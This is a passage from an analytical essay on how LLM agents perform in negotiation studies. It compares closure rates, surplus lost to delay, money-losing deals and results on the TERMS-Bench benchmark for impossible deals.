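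The closure rate alone doesn't show whether agents passed the harder part of that test. A pair that agrees on a professional development budget of zero counts the same as one that agrees on $2,500, although the first pair gave up 4,800 points. An instruction to minimize the employer's costs may make the manager more likely to make this mistake. The study doesn't report how often agents agreed on the option both preferred.

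The study also can't show whether the mix of issues caused any of the failures, because the researchers didn't vary it within an exercise, and New Recruit and Rubbermind differ in story, fallbacks and number of options as well. A direct test could replace the compatible budget with a distributive issue while keeping the value of an even split the same. If agents then agreed less often, the shared interest had been helping them reach a deal.

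No people negotiated under the same conditions. People can usually see a clock, and even without one they have some sense of time passing. But the instructions told each agent to maximize its own points, and individualistic people also failed more often under time pressure in Carnevale and Lawler's experiment. People given these instructions and four minutes to settle seven issues might not do well either.

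### When nearly every deal closes

Serious losses can also occur when agents reach a deal in most negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller's cost was $30 a unit and the buyer could resell at $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40.

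The payment is a distributive issue, the quantity is closer to an integrative one, and the exercise has no compatible issue. For a given payment, the buyer wants more units and the seller wants to supply fewer, but their joint profit is highest in between, at about 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low.

The agents had up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced their payoffs. At a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81 percent of the same deal in the first. At 0.4, it is worth 16 percent. Because of this discounting, the agents lost almost 30 percent of the possible surplus to delay, even though they nearly always reached a deal.

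Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max each achieved 98.7 percent of the possible surplus before the penalty for delay. After the penalty, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79.3 percent, with an average of 2.45 rounds, while Qwen3-Max kept 50.8 percent, with an average of 3.75 rounds. The two would look about equally good if they were judged by how often they reached a deal or by the terms of their deals.

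These losses depend on the discount factors chosen by Liang and Xu, who describe the discounted figures as a stress test. Two agents can exchange another round of offers in seconds, which usually costs a company almost nothing. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve each offer.

The agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but one side still lost money in 6.5 percent of deals. The rate was 36.2 percent for the small, older GPT-4o-mini and zero for the most capable models from each company. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, perhaps because a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate sales. A profitable contract was always available, so an agent offered a losing one should have kept bargaining.

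### When no deal is right

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave each model 1,800 price negotiations against a programmed opponent. In a third of them, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the only right outcome was no deal. In another third, a deal was possible and the opponent tended to be in more of a hurry than usual, which the agent had to notice for itself.

An agent that made a deal in every negotiation would therefore be wrong a third of the time. When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95 percent of the time. When no deal was possible, none of the models agreed to one more than 0.17 percent of the time.

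The models differed much more in how much of the available surplus they captured than in how often they closed possible deals. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest closure rate, 99.9 percent, but captured only 52 percent of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 percent of possible deals and captured 69 percent. A simple program that gave up 30 percent of its remaining room to concede with each offer also closed 99.9 percent, but captured only 39 percent.

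The near-perfect record on impossible deals is less impressive than it sounds. The programmed opponent never accepts a price beyond its limit, so an agent can avoid a bad deal by checking one price against the agent's own limit. As in PieArena's Site Purchase, the agent never has to add up the value of a whole package.

The decision was harder in an extension of the benchmark, where agents had to calculate their profit from the price, resale value, costs and number of units. GPT-4o-mini, which had made no bad deals in the basic test, lost money on about a third of the deals it closed and walked away from 66 percent of the negotiations. It refused too many good deals and accepted too many bad ones, errors that partly cancel out in a closure rate.
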